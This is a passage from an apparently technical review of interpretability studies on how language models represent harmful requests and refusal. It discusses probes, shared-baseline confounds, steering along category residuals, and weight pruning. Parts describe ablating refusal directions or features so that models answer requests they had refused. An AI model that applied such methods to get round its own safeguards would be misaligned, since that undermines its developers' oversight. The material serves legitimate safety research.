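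Mixing of this kind can badly distort the count. Jin and colleagues simulated eight-dimensional activations containing a concept that requires exactly two directions, then removed one direction at a time until the concept could no longer be predicted. This took two removals in the original coordinates. When they repeated the test under 200 different invertible transformations of the activations, it took eight removals every time, the maximum possible. The cosine similarities between probes also depend on the coordinates, and so does the effective rank computed from them. Rescaling some of the numbers in an activation, with matching changes to the probes, leaves every score unchanged but alters the angles between the weight vectors.

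The two-number example cannot fully explain Shah and colleagues' result. In the example, accuracy falls from 100% to 65%, the highest the second probe reaches at any strength of mixing, whereas Llama's probes lost only three points. A likelier explanation is that CatQA questions and Alpaca prompts differ in so many ways besides harm that losing one direction barely lowers accuracy.

The ablation also left part of the dominant direction in place, because it removed only one probe's direction before training that probe's replacement. If the removed direction has a squared cosine similarity of 0.95 with the dominant direction, removing it leaves a component of the dominant direction with 22% of the original length. A stricter test would remove all 55 directions before training new probes. If the new probes still did well on whole prompts held out from training, information about harm would have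 to extend beyond the harmfulness subspace as Shah and colleagues constructed it.

### Clusters of probes and kinds of harm

The small differences between the probes could still reflect kinds of harm. If they did, the probes for phishing and identity theft, for example, should be closer to each other than to the probe for self-harm. Shah and colleagues looked for such groups with k-means, a method that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest group average and then recalculates the averages. K-means depends only on the differences between vectors, so subtracting the average probe from all 55 would not change the groups.

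They compared the resulting groups with CatQA's 11 categories using the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of items that both groupings place together and corrects for the number expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0. CatQA places 110 of the 1,485 pairs of subcategories in the same category. A random division into eleven groups of five would put about eight of those 110 pairs together.

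The mean index over Llama's 32 layers was about 0.0003. The highest value was 0.072, at layer 18, and the lowest was −0.056, at layer 19. Fourteen layers had positive values and 18 had negative ones. If the k-means groups also had five members each, 0.072 would mean they reproduced about 15 of the 110 pairs. Random groupings of that size typically deviate from zero by about 0.03, so the scatter between layers is close to what chance would produce.

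The differences between the probes thus do not follow CatQA's categories. This may be because ten prompts per subcategory are too few to estimate a small difference, in which case most of the variation is noise. The categories may also be a poor standard because they overlap, so a sensible clustering that put "weapons" and "weapon making" together would score lower. Differences in the lengths of the weight vectors would also affect k-means, even if they were unrelated to the kind of harm.

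Shah and colleagues could have measured the noise by retraining each probe on ten different questions from the same subcategory. If two phishing probes differed as much as a phishing probe and a self-harm probe, the remaining variation would mean little. They do not report such a test, and it would require new questions because CatQA has only ten per subcategory.

Joad and colleagues ran this check on their directions for different types of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. They repeatedly drew 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 benign ones, and computed the difference in means each time. Directions for the same type had average cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 typically for different types. The smallest sources contained only 50 prompts, so some samples overlapped, but sources with over a thousand prompts gave similar figures. Sampling noise therefore explains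 little of the difference between the directions for different types.

Their directions also formed groups that broadly matched the types of refusal, but the main division was between requests that break safety or content rules and requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. This distinction is much coarser than the one between fraud and malware, so the result doesn't conflict with the failed clustering of the CatQA probes. Park and colleagues provide better evidence on CatQA's own categories. They removed the general harm direction from the categories' directions and found that, for some categories, the remainder still affected whether a model judged a request harmful.

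## Whether the shared direction comes from the model or from the data

All 55 of Shah and colleagues' probes contrast CatQA questions with Alpaca prompts. Their directions could therefore be nearly parallel because CatQA questions differ from Alpaca prompts in the same way for every kind of harm. The dominant direction would then mainly reflect the difference between the datasets, and its large share of the energy would be weak evidence about how the model represents harm.

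### The effect of a shared baseline

The objection is easiest to state for differences in means. Let mᵢ be the average activation for subcategory i, m the average over all 55 subcategories, and a the average for the Alpaca prompts. The direction for subcategory i is then

mᵢ − a = (m − a) + (mᵢ − m)

The first part, m − a, is the same for every subcategory. It contains every average difference between CatQA questions and Alpaca prompts, including harmfulness but also the opening "How can I", the question form and the style of the language model that wrote the questions. Only the second part is specific to a kind of harm. A trained probe does not split so exactly into these two parts, but it learns from the same contrast.

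The energy divides between the offset and the specific parts, as it did between the average probe and the differences from it. If the specific parts are at right angles to the offset, and the offset is r times their typical (root-mean-square) length, the offset's share of the energy is

r² / (r² + 1)

This reaches 95% when r is about 4.4. The calculation doesn't depend on what the offset means. If the offset were 4.4 times as large as the differences between kinds of harm, the effective rank would be 1 whether the datasets differed only in style or only in harmfulness.

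A shared baseline makes directions similar even if the baseline prompts are not unusual. If the averages of three groups of prompts are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from one corner to the other two meet at 60°, a cosine similarity of 0.5. Fifty-five unrelated topics and one harmless set, all equally far apart, would therefore give 55 directions with about 51% of their energy in the top component. That is a fairer comparison for the Llama result than the 2% expected from random directions.

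For the similarity to rise from 0.5 to the value of about 0.95 that the Llama probes imply, the Alpaca average would have to be just over three times as far from each subcategory as the subcategories are from one another. This could happen because the model represents harmful requests as a group, or because one language model wrote all the CatQA questions to the same pattern.

### The missing control

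One could test this directly by repeating Shah and colleagues' procedure with 55 harmless topics, such as baking, bicycle repair and learning Spanish, in place of the harms. The same language model would write ten "How can I" questions on each topic, and each probe would contrast one topic with the same Alpaca prompts. If the top component again held about 95% of the energy, the low rank would come from the design. If it held much less, harm would be the most likely explanation for the difference. Shah and colleagues do not report such a control, and nobody else appears to have run it on CatQA.

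The closest substitute comes from *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). Reblitz-Richardson trained three groups of probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model without chat training. The first group covered six unrelated concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), each contrasted with its own neutral sentences, matched in length, structure and subject. The second group contrasted the same six concepts with one shared set of 40 neutral statements. The third group covered six moral themes, such as care versus harm and fairness versus cheating, each with matched neutral sentences.

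| Probes | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine similarity | Energy in the top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated concepts | Matched to each concept | 0.01 | 18% |
| Six moral themes | Matched to each theme | 0.24 | 39% |
| Six unrelated concepts | One shared set | 0.53 | 61% |

Six perpendicular directions would have 17% of their energy in the top component. Sharing the neutral sentences was therefore enough to give six unrelated directions a clear dominant direction. Their mean similarity of 0.53 is close to the 0.5 of the equilateral triangle. All six probes classified perfectly at their best layer in both versions, so the effect could not be detected from their accuracy.

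The experiment also limits how much a shared baseline can explain. Fifty-five directions with a pairwise similarity of 0.53 would have about 54% of their energy in the top component, far below 95%. The CatQA questions must therefore have more in common than these six concepts did, though what they share could still be their wording. The moral themes show that a common component can remain after matching, but Reblitz-Richardson notes that it may reflect emotional charge rather than morality. The evidence comes from a single small model and from statements rather than requests.

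*The Pain Axis* (2026) gives a second example of how much the choice of baseline can change these figures. Its direction for pain has cosine similarities of 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion when all three share a neutral baseline. The similarities drop to 0.08 and 0.14 when the baseline pools control sentences, including fearful and negative ones. The paper attributes the higher values to something that all aversive states share. That is plausible for 0.77, but 0.58 is only slightly above the 0.5 that would result if pain, fear and the neutral baseline were all equally far from one another.

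Comparing two kinds of request directly avoids the problem because it needs no harmless set. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) does this in Gemma-2-9B-IT for harmful requests and questions about the model itself. Two probes, each trained to separate one kind from ordinary prompts, had directions 75° apart (cosine similarity 0.26), so a shared baseline does not force trained probes to be nearly parallel. A classifier trained to separate the two kinds from each other did so perfectly, with average scores of +81 for harmful requests, −78 for questions about the model and +3 for ordinary prompts. The baseline therefore can't be the source of the difference between the two kinds, though differences in wording could still contribute. Applied to CatQA, the same method would, for example, contrast phishing directly with self-harm.

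### Probes that learn the style of a dataset

The CatQA offset could be mostly style, because probes trained to detect harmful requests readily learn style. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer activation in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from one of two datasets. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on unseen prompts from the same sources, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

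For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Shah and colleagues used, the better classifier flagged 29% of the prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. It correctly labeled as harmless 86% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions. Wang and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC for this test, so a misplaced cutoff could again partly explain the low detection rates.

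Their other experiments tell us more about what the classifiers learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words or short sequences of words, reached 84–100% accuracy on prompts from familiar sources, and usually more than 95%. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate on such prompts without using the model's internals.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocuous while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". It then rephrased these harmless versions so that they no longer had the form of the originals. The table shows accuracy for classifiers trained on the original prompts and Alpaca, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

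| Test prompts | From AdvBench | From HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original harmful prompts | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Harmless content in the same form | 20.6% | 21.0% |
| The same harmless content, rephrased | 96.0% | 98.0% |

In the AdvBench column, the classifier called 99.5% of the originals harmful, 79.4% of the harmless versions and 4% of the rephrased ones. Removing the harm lowered the rate by 20 points, and rephrasing lowered it by another 75. The test is somewhat harsh because GPT-4o had to choose replacement words that sound like the originals, which may have made some sentences unnatural. Still, if the classifier mainly detected harm, rephrasing should not have lowered the rate so much more than removing the harm did.

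The classifiers also reacted to individual words. On XSTest, a set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", they wrongly flagged 40–80% of the prompts.

The problem persisted across layers and types of classifier, and also appeared in models without chat training. Classifiers on Llama's first layer, where the model has done little processing, scored 97.9% on familiar prompts but caught 23% of AdvBench. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemma, Llama and Qwen models whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly labelled at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench, and nearly all of Alpaca and Dolly. The models could evidently use information that the probes missed. That test used the original prompts, so it does not show how the models would have labelled the harmless rewrites.

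The offset can even come mostly from punctuation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used the last token of each instruction to compute harm directions for 1-billion-parameter models from 75 separate pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of that token accounted for 97–99% of the variation between prompts along the direction. Among these instructions, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

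Chang and colleagues decided not to use the direction as a comparison for refusal. It may still have partly reflected something other than how the prompts ended, because after they subtracted the average score for each final token, the remaining scores still correlated at 0.74 between models trained on the same data. Shah and colleagues' probes used every token of each prompt, so a missing full stop could not dominate them as much, but a shared opening such as "How can I" might.

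Probes trained on many datasets do better on unfamiliar prompts. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 benchmarks of attacks and ordinary chat, leaving out one at a time for testing. Directions for malicious prompts transferred to new sources with an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 in Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.74 in Gemma-4-12B. Appending a short instruction that asked the model to classify the request raised Gemma's AUROC to 0.93.

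This is some evidence that models represent malicious requests from different sources along a common direction. David and Fomin also cite earlier work in which Fomin found that AUROC fell by 8 to 16 points on unseen datasets and that dataset-specific features did not cause the drop. This drop is milder than the collapse Wang and colleagues describe, partly because AUROC doesn't depend on whether the cutoff is well placed. However, David and Fomin ranked the harmful prompts from every source against the same pool of harmless ones, so some of the agreement may again come from a shared baseline. They do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. An instruction to sort requests into classes called "A" and "B" improved the results about as much as one that named the classes malicious and benign.

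Shah and colleagues' probes are more like those of Wang and colleagues, since each was trained on one harmful dataset and Alpaca. They also failed to flag many HarmBench prompts. High test accuracy from probes trained this way supports the data explanation at least as much as the model explanation.

### Harm directions during training

Testing an untrained network is another way to separate the two explanations. Its weights are random, so they contain no information about harm. If a direction computed from its activations still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, the distinction must come from differences in the text.

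In a 2026 technical report, Maruyama and Pace applied this test to OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints saved throughout its training. They used 39 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the finished chat model. Their harmful prompts came from the seven most common categories of the BeaverTails dataset: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. At each checkpoint, they computed a difference in means for each category from 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 Alpaca prompts, and kept about 150 more per category for testing. They also computed a general direction from a balanced mix of all seven categories. They took the activations from the residual stream at layer 15, where the general direction had the highest AUROC in the finished model.

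The directions separated unseen BeaverTails prompts from unseen Alpaca prompts almost as well at initialisation as later in training, with AUROCs around 0.9. Even a random network assigns different vectors to different tokens, so a difference in means can pick up words more common in one dataset. The curves for all seven categories were also nearly identical throughout training, which suggests they reflected something common to the whole set-up.

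Maruyama and Pace then tried to remove these cues by having a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. For some categories, this reduced the AUROC at early checkpoints to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it remained near 1 even at initialisation, so other cues must have survived the rewriting. After chat training began, AUROC was high on the rewritten prompts too, as one would expect if the later directions also captured meaning.

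The strictest test used Wang and colleagues' prompts, which pair each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form. On these prompts, AUROC started near chance and rose fairly steadily during training. When Maruyama and Pace replaced the harmless requests with the rephrased versions, early AUROC went up again, so a difference in sentence structure alone was enough to make an untrained network appear to detect harm. The rise on matched prompts, however, favours the model explanation, because only training changed.

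Randomly reassigning the harmful and harmless labels 20 times gave a mean AUROC of 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but single runs varied widely at late checkpoints, so one high score there could occur by chance. A truthfulness direction computed from statements about cities did not start near the ceiling, so high scores at initialisation are not inevitable. They probably depend on how much the datasets differ in wording.

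The seven harm directions had a common component but remained distinct. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs formed a fairly tight cluster. Discrimination and hate speech were further from it, and privacy was the clearest outlier. Each category's similarity to the general direction changed sharply over roughly the first thousand training steps and then stayed broadly stable. The main exception was that training the model to follow instructions initially brought privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general direction.

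The untrained network already showed some of this arrangement, so the text must be responsible for part of it, including part of the similarity between the categories. Maruyama and Pace do not know whether privacy differs from the other categories because of how the dataset's compilers chose and labelled the privacy prompts or because the model represents privacy differently.

This looks less uniform than the Llama result, although both studies used Alpaca as the baseline. The studies used different models, activation sites, methods and numbers of prompts per category (1,000 in one and ten in the other), so comparing them can't isolate the reason. BeaverTails prompts also probably vary more in wording than CatQA questions. If so, the offset would be smaller relative to the differences between categories, and the directions would be further apart.

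Maruyama and Pace also tested whether the directions affect behaviour. They took directions from six checkpoints and added or subtracted them in the finished chat model at strengths of 1 to 2. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, a direct response or incoherent. Half the test questions were harmful and half harmless, and the unmodified model refused about 31% of the full set. Pushing activations towards harm raised refusals sharply, sometimes until the model refused nearly every question, but pushing them away from harm lowered refusals only modestly.

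Some of this asymmetry arises because refusals could rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. Maruyama and Pace interpret it as a sign that harmfulness is one of several inputs to refusal, so that reducing harmfulness does not switch refusal off. They measured refusals but not how harmful the answers were.

A direction's effect depended heavily on which checkpoint it came from. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the model incoherent or, after rescaling, did not control refusals reliably. Those from later in pretraining had modest effects, and those computed after chat training began had much larger ones. The earliest directions had separated ordinary test prompts very well, which shows that a direction can classify prompts by style alone without usefully affecting behaviour. A difference in style alone is unlikely to make a model refuse harmless questions, so the later directions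 must contain something that affects the model's decision to refuse.

### Evidence from removing weights

A mechanism shared between kinds of harm would be more convincing if it also appeared in an experiment without probes or differences in means. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for one among the model's parameters, or weights. For each weight w they calculated

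I = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, averaged over a set of examples. Setting the weight to zero changes L by about −I. If w is 2 and the gradient ∂L/∂w is −0.5, for instance, I is −1, and removing the weight should raise L by about 1, making the harmful answer less likely. The researchers selected the weights with the most negative scores, left out any that were important for harmless Alpaca tasks, and set the rest to zero.

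In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, removing 0.0005–0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model of 8 billion) greatly reduced harmful answers. The tests included conditions that get around a model's usual refusals, so more frequent refusal cannot explain the whole reduction. Most general abilities changed little. Removing a similar number of randomly chosen weights, or the weights next in the ranking, did not have the same effect.

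Removing the weights identified from one kind of harm also reduced the others. Removing the malware weights, for example, substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. Orgad and colleagues excluded prompts that belonged to both the category used to find the weights and the one used for testing, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, but the weights for a harmful category and for trivia questions hardly overlapped.

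This result is the strongest evidence here that the model handles different harms through shared parts. The effect is a change in what the model writes, which a probe's accuracy does not measure, and it extends to categories that weren't used to choose the weights. The comparison with trivia is less decisive because trivia answers are short facts, while harmful answers are often long instructions. Some of the overlap between harms may therefore come from the form of the answers rather than their harmfulness. Excluding weights that matter for Alpaca reduces this concern, but harmless instructions would have been a better comparison.

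The weights are not entirely specific to harm. The pruned models also refused more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about personal finance, and their scores fell most on tests of following instructions. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are the whole mechanism, since a model with only those weights would not work.

They pruned weights that help the model write harmful answers, whereas Shah and colleagues trained their probes on activations from harmful questions. After pruning, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous, and writing, refusing, explaining and recognising relied on largely separate weights. A shared mechanism for writing harmful text makes a shared representation of harmful requests more plausible, but it cannot confirm that the dominant direction is that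 representation.

Safety training seems to produce much of this structure. In chat models with safety training, harmful answers were easier to remove without damaging other abilities than in the models they came from. In checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the model that Maruyama and Pace studied, the separation held independently of refusal only after the developers trained the model to prefer acceptable answers to unacceptable ones. This fits the stronger steering effects that Maruyama and Pace found after chat training began. Dataset style does not easily explain either result, because it stays the same at every checkpoint.

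Both explanations are therefore partly right. The transfer of pruned weights, the steering effects and the rising AUROC on matched prompts suggest that the model shares a component across kinds of harm. The untrained network's scores, the harmless rewrites and the unrelated concepts with a common baseline suggest that the datasets are also a major source of similar directions. We can't tell from these results how much of the 95% in Llama's top component comes from each. Matched prompts, such as the pairs that Park and colleagues wrote for CatQA's categories, can give a better estimate because they remove most of the stylistic offset.

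## What remains in each category after the shared direction is taken out

A direction with 95% of the energy leaves 5% unexplained, and energy does not measure how strongly a model responds to a direction. Park and colleagues built on Shah and colleagues' finding by removing the shared direction from each CatQA category's direction, then steering Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along the remainder.

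### Computing the category residual

The direction for a category, v_c, is the difference in means over its 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. A twelfth set of 100 pairs, drawn about evenly from all 11 categories, gives the general harm direction, v_g. At each layer, the category residual is

r_c = v_c − (v_c·v̂_g)v̂_g

where v̂_g is v_g scaled to length one. This is the ablation formula applied to a direction instead of an activation, so the residual is at right angles to the general harm direction.

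Suppose there were only two categories, with directions (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their average is (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves residuals of (0, 1) and (0, −1). The top component holds 96% of the energy, so the effective rank is 1 at a 95% threshold, even though the residuals point in opposite directions.

The pooled set makes v_g close to the average of the 11 category directions. If v_g were exactly that average, the 11 residuals would add up to zero, so they could not all point the same way.

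A residual can still contain features that its category shares with some others. If hate speech and adult content share a feature that fraud and malware lack, such as offensive language, that feature stays in both residuals. Park and colleagues do not report how similar the residuals are to one another, or how long they are.

The missing lengths matter because the first two experiments scaled every residual to the same size:

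x′ = x + α|v_g|r̂_c

Here r̂_c is the residual scaled to length one. The strength α was 0.25 in Gemma and Llama, and 0.6 in Qwen, where 0.25 changed little. If a category's direction is as long as v_g and has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it, the residual before scaling is 0.24 times as long as v_g, which is about the size of the push in Gemma and Llama. For the residual to be as long as the Qwen push, the similarity would have to be 0.8. The researchers also added the residual at every layer, and the residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total push grows with depth. These experiments therefore show what adding a residual can do, but not how much the residual contributes when a model processes an ordinary harmful request.

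### Effects on harm judgements

For the first experiment, Park and colleagues adapted a test from Zhao and colleagues. They asked the model whether a harmless Alpaca instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. They then added a category residual to the activations for the instruction's tokens and counted how many more answers became "Certainly". They used 100 instructions, leaving out any that the unmodified model refused.

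The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller positive effects. The other five (malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice) had little or none.

The categories fell in nearly the same order in all three models. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. A second set of 100 instructions gave similar results. Effect sizes can't be compared between Qwen and the other two models because the strengths differed.

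Park and colleagues did not report a random-direction control for this experiment, but the differences between categories partly serve the same purpose. Every residual in a model had the same length at a given layer, so length alone can't explain why the hate residual had a large effect and the fraud residual almost none.

They conclude that some residuals carry harmfulness, while others mainly capture what a category is about. The strong residuals may also represent subject matter, but of a kind the model treats as harmful in itself. One adult-content pair contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, so the residual may represent sexual content. Adding it to a recipe request could lead the model to judge the request harmful for the same reason it would judge any sexual request harmful. One fraud pair contrasts filing for a tax refund with a stolen ID and filing for one's own.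 Tax refunds are not harmful in themselves, and what makes the first request harmful may lie mostly along the general direction, which the residual excludes.

Asking the steered model what the instruction was about could help distinguish these explanations. Both are consistent with the agreement between models, because all three sets of residuals come from the same categories and the same kind of prompt pair.

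This test may also miss some effects of the five weak residuals. The models should answer "No" to nearly every harmless instruction without steering, so a residual that makes requests seem *less* harmful can barely lower the number of "Yes" answers. Some of the residuals may have this effect, since they must roughly balance one another. Adding them to harmful requests would be a better test.

### Effects on refusals

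The second experiment gave the model the harmless instructions directly, added the residual to every token of the instruction and the chat template after it, and counted how many answers became refusals. The category rankings were less consistent across models, with rank correlations of 0.80 for Gemma and Llama, 0.75 for Gemma and Qwen, and 0.59 for Llama and Qwen. Two unrelated rankings of 11 categories would correlate at 0.59 or more about 3% of the time. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

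Within each model, residuals that raised harm judgements also tended to raise refusals, with rank correlations of 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. There were clear exceptions in Qwen:

| Residual added to Qwen | Increase in harm judgements | Answers that became refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

Out of 99 prompts, the hate residual turned 60 more judgements into "Certainly" but only one answer into a refusal, while the illegal-activity residual changed five judgements and seven answers. The hate result is strong evidence that a direction can change a model's stated judgement of harm without making it refuse. The evidence that the two residuals differ in their effect on refusals is weaker, because a gap of six prompts is only borderline distinguishable from chance and Park and colleagues chose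 this pair of categories as an illustration.

Prompt selection may help explain the second row. The model refused every harmful prompt used to find the directions, so each category's direction can include a signal for refusal as well as one for harm. Subtracting the general direction removes the part of that signal common to all categories, but any part specific to refusing illegal requests would remain. The two tests also steered different tokens, which could separate judgements from refusals.

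Measurement error matters more when refusals are this rare. Park and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of ten phrases, including "I can't" and "advise against", which also appear in ordinary helpful answers. When Joad and colleagues checked this kind of phrase matching against human labels, it agreed with them on 90% of responses, while the classifier WildGuard agreed on 96%. Their prompts were chosen to be hard to classify, so the error rate on Alpaca instructions is probably lower.

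### How a direction at right angles to harm can increase it

The third experiment tested how adding a residual at one layer affects later layers. Park and colleagues scaled the residual to 20%, 40% or 60% of the activation's length and added it to the last token of a harmless instruction. At each later layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and that layer's general harm direction, then averaged the change in similarity from the unsteered model across those layers.

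Most residuals raised this similarity more than random directions did, although both were orthogonal to the general harm direction at the layer where the researchers added them. The effect was typically largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers, and it grew with steering strength.

The random directions are a necessary control because adding any long vector to an activation can change its cosine similarity with the general harm direction. For example, suppose a harmless prompt's activation has a cosine of −0.20 with that direction. Adding a vector 60% as long as the activation, at right angles to both, makes the activation 17% longer and raises the cosine to −0.17 without adding anything harmful. However, random directions probably don't resemble anything the model normally computes, so they may have little effect on later layers. Directions between harmless topics,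 such as cooking and gardening, would be a stricter control.

A residual can become aligned with the general harm direction even if later layers leave the residual unchanged, because that direction differs from layer to layer. Suppose the general harm direction is (1, 0) at layer 12 and (4, 3) at layer 20. A residual of (0, 1) added at layer 12 has a cosine of 0 with the layer 12 direction and 0.6 with the layer 20 direction.

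Alternatively, a later block may use what remains in a category to write general harm into the residual stream. Suppose the two categories again have directions (5, 1) and (5, −1), and a later layer computes its harm score as the first number plus five times the second. The first category then scores 10 and the second scores 0. Keeping only the top component, which has 96% of the energy, would give a score of 5 for both. Energy doesn't measure how much weight later layers give a component, so a high share of energy in one component is not a reason to ignore the others.

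In both examples the later layers are linear, so pushing along opposite residuals has opposite effects. If the residuals sum to zero and every later step is linear, some residuals must lower general harm whenever others raise it. But most residuals raised it more than random directions did. A linear model could still produce this result if a few residuals lowered harm strongly, but a nonlinear step is a simpler explanation. An MLP block can respond to the size of the second number regardless of its sign, so that (0, 1) and (0, −1) both increase the harm score. A model that recognised several kinds of harmful content separately and then combined them into a general judgement would behave this way.

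Park and colleagues did not test which route applies in their models. Comparing each residual with the general harm direction at later layers would show how much of the effect comes from changes in that direction alone. In either case, removing the general harm direction at one layer may not keep it out of later ones.

Their evidence comes from three models of similar size, one list of harms and directions taken at one token position. It also doesn't show how large the residuals are in practice. A category's distance from the general direction may be a poor predictor of its residual's effect. Privacy was the clearest outlier among the harm directions in OLMo 3, but its residual had only a small effect here.

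### Distinct directions for refusals and for steps in reasoning

Other researchers have also found separate directions for different kinds of refusal or harmful behaviour. Joad and colleagues compared kinds of refusal, as did *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared steps in the reasoning that some models write before answering. How distinct the directions look depends on what each study compared.

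| Study | Contrast used for each direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | One kind of request to decline, against a shared set of harmless prompts | 0.73–0.92 among four kinds of objectionable request; 0.33–0.67 between these and requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities |
| *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* | Harmful requests or questions about the model, against the same ordinary questions | About 0.25 |
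| Kakkar and colleagues | Sentences with one role in the reasoning, against sentences with any other role | Near 0 for several selected pairs |

Joad and colleagues compared four kinds of objectionable request in Gemma: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. The directions for hate speech and crime were the most alike, with a similarity of 0.92, or an angle of about 24°. That angle is well above the sampling noise, which is about 8° for either direction. Despite the high similarity, removing one direction from the other leaves a substantial residual, with 40% of the original length.

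The lower similarities, between objectionable requests and requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities, are close to 0.5. A shared baseline produces that value when all the groups are equally far apart, so these similarities are weak evidence that all refusals have something in common.

Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of their 11 directions made the models refuse more, and that the choice of direction mainly affected how they refused. They used a language model to classify the refusals. When they steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it cited its limitations as an AI in every refusal. When they steered it along the direction for incomplete requests, it said the request was unclear in 76% of refusals. The pattern was less consistent in Llama and Qwen. The directions for the four kinds of objectionable request all led mostly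 to refusals on safety or ethical grounds, so this test does not distinguish one kind of harm from another.

The claim that the directions have nearly the same effect on refusal rates is based partly on results from strong steering. At a strength of 100, Gemma refused nearly everything whichever direction the researchers used. At 30, it refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction.

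Ablation gave less clear results. In Gemma, ablating the direction for any single kind of request turned at most 14% of refusals into answers. Joad and colleagues report 81% for a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds, which they take as evidence of a shared core. According to their appendix, however, 81% was the best of five samples for a method that used only short questions the model had clearly refused. Simple mixtures of the 11 kinds averaged 43–46%.

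The choice of prompts also mattered within a single dataset, WildGuardMix. Ablating the direction found with one set of 32 harmful prompts turned 2% of refusals into answers, while ablating the direction found with another set of 32 turned 76%. A weak effect may therefore be due to the particular prompts rather than the kind of refusal.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* provides more direct evidence that refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model depend on partly separate parts of an activation. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Setting the 250 features most associated with harmful requests to zero lowered Gemma's refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, but Gemma still refused every question about itself. Setting the 250 features most associated with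 questions about the model to zero lowered refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%.

These rates count evasive answers as refusals if they contain typical refusal wording. In a separate classification by a language model, much of the second drop was a shift from outright refusal, which fell from 65% to 40%, to evasion, which rose from 35% to 50%. The tests used at most 20 prompts of each kind and compared harmful requests with questions about the model, not two kinds of harm.

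On questions about the model, adding the difference in means for harmful requests mainly changed the wording of the answers. Phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1–2.2 for random directions. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions. The phrase list included some standard refusals, such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic answers.

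Kakkar and colleagues used much finer categories. They collected 1,018 reasoning traces, containing 56,931 sentences, that four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters wrote in response to harmful requests. Each sentence has one of 16 labels for its role, such as overriding a refusal, supplying harmful knowledge or explaining how to avoid detection. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used these as examples to label the whole collection.

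In QwQ-32B, the directions for supplying harmful knowledge and for avoiding detection were at right angles throughout the network. Kakkar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model distinguishes different ways of being harmful. However, subtracting the mean for all other roles from each role's mean tends to produce directions at nearly right angles. If 16 roles are equally common and their means are equally far apart, any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of −1/15, or about −0.07. The subtraction removes anything common to all the sentences. It also removes much of what the harmful ones share, because 69% of the sentences have harmful roles. Near-zero similarities are therefore compatible with a strong general harm direction.

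Their classification results are better evidence that the activations distinguish these roles. With one linear probe per role, the highest-scoring probe gave the correct label for 62–67% of sentences, and the correct label was among the top five for at least 97%. Differences in means were less accurate, at 34–55%. For comparison, the most common label covers 39% of the collection. Some of the probes' accuracy may come from stock phrases, because the labelling instructions assigned openings such as "Okay, so I need to figure out" to a single role unless the model was taking on a harmful identity.

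## How harmfulness differs from refusal

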